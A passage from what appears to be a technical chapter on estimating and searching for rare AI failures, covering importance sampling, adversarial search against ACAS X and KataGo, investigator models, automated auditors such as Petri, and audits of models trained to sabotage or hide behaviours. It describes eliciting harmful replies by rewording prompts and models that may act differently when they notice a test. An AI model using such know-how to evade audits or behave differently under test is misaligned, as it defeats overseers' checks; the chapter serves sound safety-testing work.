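Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used failures from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell much more often. Their predictor takes the starting posture, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the humanoid's actions, and estimates the probability of a fall. The data already existed because they had recorded every training episode.

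This works if weaker and stronger versions of an agent have trouble with the same starting conditions. Suppose the probability of failure is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the starting conditions and $h$ on the version of the agent. The predictor can learn $g$ from weak agents that fail often. Its estimate of $h$ for the final agent may be badly wrong, but the error multiplies every prediction by the same number, which leaves the proposal unchanged.

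Uesato and colleagues draw from the proposal by picking ordinary starting conditions at random and accepting each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. Running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with simulating an episode, so they can reject most of the conditions they draw.

They also used the predictor simply to find failures. For each attempt, they drew 10,000 postures, ran the humanoid from the one that looked most dangerous, and repeated this until it fell. They tested both uses on five humanoids and five simulated racing drivers. For the drivers, the starting conditions are the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The search results below are medians, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time:

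| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid, the median search took six minutes instead of 77 hours, although training the predictor added 70 minutes. A simpler method, which replays the starting postures that led to falls during training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because training had taught that humanoid to handle those postures but not all others.

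On the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure thousands of times faster but made estimation only 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first fall of any kind, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of fall in the right proportion.

The estimates also provide some evidence that the predictor had no large blind spot on these tasks. Uesato and colleagues measured the humanoid's true failure rate separately, using 20 million random episodes. If the proposal had almost never visited some important group of dangerous postures, its estimates would usually have been too low. Testers can't normally make this check, because it takes far more computation than the plain estimate they are trying to avoid.

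In a third experiment, they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. After about 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not distinguish between those 36. The estimator based on the predictor soon found falls in the weak versions, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would not have worked.

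If the predictor underestimates the danger of some conditions, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the loading ramp. Uesato and colleagues think underestimation is less likely because a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate danger. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to postures unlike those in its training data. As a precaution, they suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

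These precautions offer little protection against a kind of failure that appears only in the final agent. If training taught the humanoid a new way of standing that fails from a few unusual postures, no earlier version would have fallen from those postures for that reason, so the predictor could rate them as safe.

### Why weights degenerate over long runs

Many failures depend on what happens during a run, such as a gust of wind at a bad moment. To make these failures more common, the tester has to change the probabilities of disturbances at every step. Let $a_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, with ordinary distribution $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ and proposal $q(a_t \mid s_t)$. The policy and the rest of the simulator are the same in both cases, so their factors cancel, and the weight of a whole run is

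$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t)}{q(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose small bumps push the parcel robot left or right with equal probability at each step, and the proposal raises the probability of a left push to 60%. Each left push multiplies the weight by 0.83, and each right push by 1.25. After 200 steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.02, but the average weight is still 1 because a few runs have enormous weights.

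The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, 2.3 after 20 steps and about 3,500 after 200. An estimate from 10,000 runs of 200 steps can therefore be as unreliable as one from three ordinary runs. This problem, called *weight degeneracy*, arises even though the change at each step is small.

Corso and colleagues reduce it by training a proposal that depends on the state. Where a push doesn't affect safety, the proposal can keep the ordinary probabilities, so that step multiplies the weight by 1. Training starts from a proposal close to the ordinary distribution, which produces hardly any failures, so at first the most dangerous runs in each batch count as failures even if nothing went wrong. The proposal learns to make such runs more common, and the definition of failure gradually tightens until only real failures count.

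They tested this on a controller that balances an upright pendulum for 20 steps while random forces push it. The pendulum falls, either left or right, in about one run in 51,000. Each method had 50,000 runs, and they repeated every experiment ten times. Plain sampling would produce about one failure on average in that many runs, and its estimates were off by about 100% of the true rate.

A single proposal trained in this way was off by 51%. It usually learned to push the pendulum over in only one direction, so its estimate was about half the true rate. The standard deviation over the ten repetitions was only two percentage points, so repeating the test to check it would have given nearly the same wrong answer every time.

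The remedy was to train several proposals at once and assign each failing run to the proposal most likely to have produced it. With two proposals, one learned to push the pendulum to the left and the other to the right, and the average error fell to 10%. To combine $M$ proposals, Corso and colleagues weight each run by

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(\tau)}$$

A run then gets a large weight only if it is unlikely under all the proposals together.

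Making the proposal depend on the state was not enough by itself. A single proposal that ignored the state had an error of 52%, almost the same as the single state-dependent one. Two proposals that ignored the state had an error of 25%. Adding ordinary runs as a defence did not help either, probably because none of those runs failed.

A pendulum can clearly fall in two directions, but nobody knows in advance how many ways a delivery robot or a software agent can fail, so a tester cannot be sure of having enough proposals. Corso and colleagues also found in early experiments that their methods failed when there were many disturbances to control at each step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops another way of training such proposals for larger systems and longer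 runs. The method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods on four simulated systems.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

A language model's reply is also a long run, with one random choice per token. For a fixed prompt $x$, the tester wants the probability $c(x)$ that the reply is harmful. The proposal is another model $q$ that gives harmful replies more often, and the weight of a reply $y$ is the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

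$$\hat c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,k_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the model under test, and $k_i$ is 1 if a grader judges reply $i$ harmful.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier. On single replies, three of the tested models looked about equally safe. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. With 10,000 replies per request, these shares rose to 74% for Llama, 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4.

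Finding this out by plain sampling took more than three million replies per model. To reduce that number, the researchers use an altered copy of the model under test, one less likely to refuse, as their proposal. A stronger alteration makes harmful replies more common but also makes the copy less like the original, so the weights vary more.

They keep the copy close to the original in two ways. They can blend its token probabilities with the original's, which also ensures that the proposal can produce every reply the original can. They can also let the copy write only the beginning of a reply and have the original continue. Each token from the original multiplies the weight by 1, so the rest of the reply doesn't change the weight, however long it is. They use an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination of settings for each model.

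With 1,000 replies per request, the resulting estimates mostly agreed with plain estimates from 10,000. The researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from plain sampling would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

The method also worked for two faults unrelated to harmful requests, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. On 20 leading but harmless questions for each fault, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

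Estimates that take less compute make it possible to test many more prompts. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and estimated the danger of all 7,725 versions. To check whether the wordings with high estimates make the unaltered model more dangerous, they took 100 of the requests and drew 100 ordinary replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each. The share of requests that got at least one harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the wording estimated to be most dangerous.

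We know less about how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. The comparison with plain sampling left out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, the probability of harm for these requests could be anything up to about 0.03%. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower (one is five in a trillion), and 10,000 replies are too few to check them. If the altered copy seldom writes some kind of harmful reply that the original occasionally writes, these estimates could be much too low.

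Even where comparison is possible, the plain estimates are noisy. If ten of 10,000 replies are harmful, the true probability could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. Grader errors affect both methods. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. For a long conversation or an agent's work, the importance weight would be a product over every turn, and the tester would also need to simulate the user.

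### Biasing the search without a second model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoid building a second model by borrowing a technique from statistical physics. They start with an ordinary completion, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. Then they compare the two versions on some score $\phi$. If the new version moves the score in the desired direction, they keep it. If not, they keep it only with probability

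$$e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the bias. After many repetitions, the completions follow a distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$, in which extreme scores are more common. Dorman and colleagues use about ten strengths in each direction and reweight all the results together to recover the original distribution.

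They applied this to a very small model that writes children's stories, and estimated how often it produces text that is hard to read. Their biased method and plain sampling both generated about 400 million tokens. Plain sampling found few or no completions at the extremes, while the biased method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some of these estimates changed by almost their full value when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they are only rough.

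The biased samples also showed what the rare failures looked like. In many of the least readable stories, the model got stuck repeating a syllable, and it gave these texts a fairly high probability. Readability is convenient to study because nearly every change to a text raises or lowers it a little. Most replies to ordinary prompts contain no harm at all, so a yes-or-no grader would not help guide a search for harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues point out that a tester would first need a substitute score that changes gradually as a reply gets closer to being harmful.

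In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use such a score on unfinished replies. They let the unaltered model write many replies in parallel and pause at intervals. At each pause they group the replies by how likely each seems to end in failure, judging partly from the model's internal activations. They then copy replies in groups that seem likely to fail but have few members, and drop some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If a group with a total weight of 0.01 grows from one reply to four, each of the four carries a weight of 0.0025.

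The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that it is correct on average however the tester groups the replies. The tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same replies, whereas a proposal trained for the old definition might almost never produce the new kind of failure. But as with the loading ramp, being correct on average is not very reassuring. If the grouping gives no sign that a certain kind of reply is dangerous, few copies of it will survive, and most tests will miss it.

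### Rare prompts

The language-model methods described so far estimate how often a model fails on one prompt. Wu and Hilton instead vary the prompt and have the model always give its most likely output. They want to estimate how often a random prompt makes the model produce a particular token next. Because the output isn't random, $c(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and a good proposal has to produce prompts for which it is 1.

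They used three small models and eight simple distributions of prompts, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. For most combinations they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion prompts, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000. Plain sampling would almost never produce the target token in that many prompts.

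Both importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find which changes to a prompt make the target token more likely. One adjusts the probabilities at each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The separate adjustments worked better on the smallest model and the random walk worked better on the largest, where combinations probably matter more.

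On the largest model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about five. The earlier method, which extrapolates from the model's activations, was off by a factor of about nine, and guessing the same probability for every token was typically off by a factor of 14.

These errors would be larger in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would have made the error infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester would not have those probabilities. They propose an error measure that accepts estimates of zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, or the reverse.

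The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that approaches the rare event in stages, like the one for unfinished replies, but works on the model's internal activations. For example, it can reach a probability of one in a million through six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. When both kinds of error counted about equally, it beat the older extrapolation method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to rule out a catastrophe may reasonably prefer that bias.

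Wu and Hilton suggest preparing for prompts that differ from those in the test by defining a distribution wide enough to include every prompt that might occur in deployment, and estimating the failure rate under it. The earlier inequality for changed conditions would then bound the failure rate in deployment. But some prompts could be astronomically less common under a very wide distribution than in deployment, so the estimate would have to be correspondingly tiny to be reassuring.

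Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a failure only if it finds prompts that cause it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces one particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, even though treating the hash as a random number makes the approximate probability easy to calculate. Testers can base importance sampling on any method of searching for bad prompts, as long as they can calculate the weights, but the quality of the search limits the quality of the estimate.

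## Adversarial state search

Importance sampling needs a weight for every run, so testers have to know how often each condition comes up in ordinary use. If they only want to know whether a policy can fail, they can drop the weights and look for failures directly. *Adversarial state search*, which engineers also call falsification, chooses the starting state, the disturbances or the actions of other agents so as to make the policy fail. The task is to find

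$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\text{ and }\; x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1} \in X \quad\text{such that}\quad s_T \in E$$

where $S_0$ is the set of permitted starting states, $X$ the set of permitted disturbances and $E$ the set of failures. No probabilities appear here. If the testers permit an open door, the search can send the parcel robot down the wet corridor even though the door stays locked on every ordinary delivery.

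The gradient searches for counterexamples to a certificate look for one bad state at a time. A search over whole runs is harder because it has to choose many disturbances in sequence, and an early one may matter only in combination with a later one.

### Guiding the search towards likely failures

A search that ignores probability tends to produce failures that nobody could prevent. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning algorithm acts as the adversary in a simulator, where it picks a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. Its total reward for a run is

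$$G = \sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so they penalize improbable ones. $R_E$ is a fixed reward for causing a failure. The *miss distance* $d$ measures how close a harmless run came to failing.

On an ordinary delivery, the robot stops 16 centimetres from the obstacle and the disturbances have a probability close to 1, so $G$ is about −0.16. If something blocks the main corridor, which has a probability of one in 10,000, the robot crashes and $G$ is $R_E - 9.2$. With $R_E = 5$, the crash gives a $G$ of −4.2, so the adversary would do better by leaving the robot alone. With $R_E = 100$, the crash gives 90.8. A crash that needs a one-in-ten-million coincidence gives only 83.9, so the search selects the blocked corridor.

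The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* multiplies the logarithms by a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the adversary ignores how unlikely a failure is, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it hardly disturbs the policy.

Lee and colleagues maximise $G$ with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores the disturbances it has tried as the branches of a tree. Each iteration simulates one run:

1. Start at the root and follow the tree. At each point $s$, either add a new random disturbance, if there are still few branches for the number of visits, or take the existing branch $x$ with the highest value of
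$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$
2. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the run with disturbances drawn from their ordinary distribution.
3. Use the rewards from this run to update the averages $Q$ along the path.
4. If this run has the highest $G$ so far, save it.

Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward from $s$ onward after choosing $x$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search chose $x$ there. The square root is large for branches the search has seldom tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

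The algorithm chooses the seeds that determine the simulator's random numbers, and returns to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds, so it doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues needed this because they received the aircraft system they were testing as a compiled program whose state was hidden.

### When the outcome is only pass or fail

Suppose a drone crashes only if the wind comes from one particular direction out of ten at each of six steps. If the simulator reports only whether the drone crashed, a random run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the crash, and failed runs don't indicate what to try next. If the search can also see the drone drop lower with each correct gust, it can find the right direction one step at a time, in at most 60 runs.

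When no miss distance is available, Lee and colleagues replace $-d$ with a large negative constant. All harmless runs then earn the same final reward and are ranked only by plausibility. Until the search finds its first failure by chance, the reward therefore favours ordinary disturbances, which are the least likely to cause one. Srivastava's hash-based triggers, described earlier, are the extreme case, because no answer helps even an adaptive tester find a trigger.

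A badly chosen measure can also mislead the search. If the testers score the robot by its distance from the lift doors, the search will find ways to make it stop a few centimetres closer to them, and it may take a long time to try the side corridor.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018 a standards body accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS. They defined a failure as a near collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice, and the miss distance was the shortest distance between the two aircraft during the encounter.

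The search ran for 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found a near collision in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction. They flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

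The adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In almost six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of the adversarial figure. An adversarial search can prove that the simulated system can fail, but the number of failures it finds depends on how much searching is done.

Such counts can still help compare two systems if the same search is run on both. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not, starting from 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was also safer in random simulations, where its risk of near collision was 17% to 54% lower than that of TCAS, depending on the dataset. However, the ratio of 28 to 39 is not the ratio of the two systems'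 risks.

Each failure comes with a probability density, which shows roughly how plausible it is. For two of the failures that occurred only with ACAS X, the densities differ by 15 orders of magnitude. These figures depend on how accurately the simulator models pilots. Some failures involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model implies, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it gives instructions, and the simulator left these warnings out. In another failure, they could not say how the aircraft would have got into their starting positions. A failure that starts from an unreachable state does not count against the policy, so testers have to check whether each starting state is reachable.

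*Policy Validation* suggests playing back the most likely failure and being more confident in the policy if that failure is extremely implausible. This is reasonable if the search has found the most likely failure. Tree search is certain to find it only as the number of iterations grows without limit, so a search of 2,000 iterations may miss a more likely failure than the one it returns.

The plausibility penalty is also unsuitable when the danger is an attacker, who can cause improbable events on purpose. Testers should then limit the search to what the attacker can do, however rare those actions are in normal use.

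### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

In Go, the rules limit an opponent to placing stones or passing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it trains mainly on positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Like KataGo, the adversary used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies by running KataGo's own network. A game ends in a win or a loss, and an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so it would have no wins to learn from. Training therefore started against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

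KataGo's strength depends on its number of *visits*, the steps of tree search it runs before each move. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked the premature passes and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% with 4,096 visits, at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million visits, the unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of games.

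Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat this adversary, and it beats KataGo only because it reaches positions that KataGo misjudges. Human experts have learned to reach such positions without a computer. An evaluation based on KataGo's games against itself, or against strong players who play normally, would have shown superhuman play and missed this weakness.

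### Searching again after retraining

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further against the retrained program, and the adversary then won 92% of games. The extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

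They tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the design of the network. These are some of their results, together with one figure (27%) from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research:

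| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a later adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

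Most of the successful adversaries still captured a ring of stones, with small changes in its shape that would make little difference to a human defender. One adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The transformer had the same weakness to rings as the original network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program's only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does.

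The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training barely helped. But in each case, the program's near-perfect record against old adversaries did not reliably predict how it would do against a new one. Once a developer has trained a policy on a set of failures, the policy's success on them mostly shows that the training worked. The same training may have created new failures, so testers need to search the new policy for failures from the beginning.

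Searching again takes much more computing power than repairing what the last search found. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to beat them. Starting the new search from a different starting point also helps. The adversary with the 81% win rate began as an early version of the original adversary and never played any of the intermediate versions of KataGo.

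More recent evidence from Go is anecdotal. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But the match rules gave Shin a two-stone head start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), so KataGo is still far stronger than people in ordinary play. A month later the former champion Ke Jie said the best Go programs lose to deliberately chaotic moves, even with a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke gave no win rates, but his claim fits the earlier experiments.

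The pattern is similar in other domains. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran eight generations of attacks and defences on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier defences, some attacks began to target the defence itself, and some failures persisted despite every attempt to fix them. Each robot had only one run, so chance may explain much of the detail.

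*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking language model and its defenders together, so that the attacks change as the defenders improve. This made the defenders more robust on held-out tests. Attackers that were not trained this way did well mainly against the defender they had trained on. An attacker reused from the last round of testing may therefore be a weak test of the next model.

### Investigator models and automated auditors

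Searching for bad behaviour in a language model means choosing text, so researchers train other language models to do it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* starts with a *reverse model*, which takes an unwanted output and generates prompts that could have led to it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the investigator for prompts that make the output more likely. This reward works like a miss distance, because the output's probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a million long before the output appears in a sample.

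Such a reward is harder to define for a behaviour that can take many forms, such as encouraging a user to do something dangerous. A grader can recognise the behaviour in a finished reply, but if only one reply in 1,000 shows it, most attempts get no reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addresses this by sampling replies from a separate proposal model, as a talk in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains. This gives a lower bound, which Transluce calls the *propensity bound*, on how often and how strongly a model's replies match a written description.

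A bound of this kind follows from the importance sampling formula. Let $f(y)$ be the grader's score for reply $y$, above 0 and at most 1, and let $q$ be the proposal model. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ln f(y) + \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose every reply from the proposal model gets a score of 1, and the difference between the last two terms averages −6.9. The model under test then has an average score of at least $e^{-6.9}$, or about one in 1,000, on prompt $x$. If the proposal model never writes some kinds of bad reply, the bound is still valid but lower than it could be, so a low bound is not evidence of safety. An importance sampling estimate would be wrong in that case.

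The bound also applies only to the prompt that the investigator found. Transluce trains its investigators to write realistic prompts, according to its description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. Realism makes the findings more relevant but doesn't show how often users write similar prompts. To estimate that, testers need a distribution over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) builds one by drawing from a normal distribution and turning each draw into a prompt by a fixed rule. This gives a rare behaviour a well-defined, reproducible probability, but under artificial prompts rather than real traffic.

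*Automated auditors* search through whole conversations. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model invents a scenario to test a researcher's suspicion, plays the user, simulates the results of any tools and chooses each message based on the previous replies. The auditor plays the same role as the adversary in the aircraft simulator, but the search does not measure how probable its messages are. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that a first trial on 14 leading models brought out behaviours such as deception. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has since used Petri on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

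It is again uncertain whether a failure found in a simulated scenario could happen in practice, since the model may have misbehaved only because it noticed that the scenario wasn't real. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic says a later version can run the model inside the software that would surround it in real use. Bloom, another tool that now works alongside Petri, studies a chosen behaviour in more depth.

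### Measuring a searcher with planted failures

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near collision and could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it. Three of the nine adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained one after another did relatively badly against the version of KataGo they were attacking. Anyone who had stopped after one of those three might have concluded that the defence worked, but the last adversary beat all three versions.

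Language models can also search poorly for reasons unrelated to skill. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether agents would help a malicious user cause serious harm. It finds that existing auditor models either refuse to play such a user or fail to get the agent to do harmful work, so their audits make the agent look safer than it is.

Testers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting failures and counting how many it finds. For the robot, they could put a slippery patch in 20 random places in the simulated building, one at a time, and run the search on each. If the search finds all 20, its detection rate for such patches is at least $0.05^{1/20}$, or 86%, with 95% confidence.

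The detection rate shows how much an empty search is worth. Suppose the testers thought there was a 50% chance that the building contained a slippery patch. If the search detects 90% of patches and finds none, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

With a detection rate of 37%, it would fall only to 39%.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test on Anthropic's auditing methods, using three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three show only that the detection rate is above 37%, by the same calculation as for the robot. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage,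 so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours. An investigator agent questions each model over several turns, then tries to identify its hidden behaviour. The agents did best with tools that need access only to a model's outputs, but how much each tool helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted failure may therefore be far too high for another, and naturally occurring failures may differ from all the planted ones.

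*AuditBench* also found that an agent may fail to use a tool well even when the tool turns up the right explanation. Testers should therefore measure the detection rate of the whole searcher, including any person who reads the results, and remeasure it whenever they change the agent or its tools.

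## Choosing between importance sampling and adversarial search

Importance sampling and adversarial search can use the same simulator, but they answer different questions:

| | Importance sampling | Adversarial state search |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How often does the policy fail under a stated distribution? | Can anything permitted make the policy fail? |
| What testers must know | The reference distribution, and how likely each sampled run is under it and under the proposal | Which starting states and disturbances to permit |
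| Output | A failure rate with a margin of error | A failing run, or nothing |
| Silent failure | The proposal misses a kind of failure, so the estimate is too low but looks precise | The search misses every failure, so the policy looks safe |
| Main cost | Building a proposal that reaches every important kind of failure | Searching again after every change to the policy |

The choice often depends on what the testers know. A company with years of delivery logs can estimate how often its parcel robot takes the side corridor. Nobody has logs of an attack that hasn't happened yet, but testers can still list what an attacker could do, such as blocking a corridor or sending an email.

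The choice also depends on what the result is for. An operator deciding whether crashes are rare enough needs a rate, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A designer who wants to fix the policy needs an example, because they can't choose a response without seeing what went wrong. For a worrying failure of the aircraft system, *Policy Validation* suggests allowing more extreme manoeuvres, letting the system change its advice more freely, improving the solver or not deploying the system.

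### A low failure rate and an attacker

In the importance sampling example, the robot crashed on 10% of deliveries through the side corridor (region B) and 20% of those over the loading ramp (region C). It rarely used either route, so its overall crash rate was two in 10,000. Suppose testers have estimated that rate to within 1%. A thief who can divert a delivery over the ramp still has a 20% chance of making the robot crash, which is 1,000 times the estimated rate. The estimate is correct, but it averages over ordinary deliveries, and the thief doesn't choose deliveries at random. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the risk from the thief.

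The same thing can happen with language models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often three small models get school maths problems wrong. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers, gave every version the same probability, and took the majority answer from several attempts. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b was wrong only 0.0254% of the time. On another, about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of its errors came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. An average error rate over all versions hides this concentration, but somebody who wants a wrong answer could exploit it by choosing versions with 2/7.

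An estimate for one prompt is even narrower. Yang and colleagues tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion, but always for a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* calls a single-query estimate "a poor proxy for deployment behavior" because innocent rewording can change the probability of harm so much. An attacker can exploit this by trying many wordings and keeping the one that works.

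Adversarial search looks for the attacker's best option. Once it has found the ramp, testers can run the robot there 100 times and learn that an attacker who gets it onto the ramp succeeds about 20% of the time. The search may have missed a better attack, so this rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. It also doesn't show how often anyone will attempt the attack.

### Searching first, then sampling

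In the earlier example, importance sampling usually gave the testers half the true crash rate when they hadn't thought of the ramp. Searching for failures first can prevent this, if the search doesn't stop at the first kind it finds. Falsification methods tend to settle on a single kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). So after the search finds the side corridor, the testers remove that corridor from the permitted states, search again, and find the ramp.

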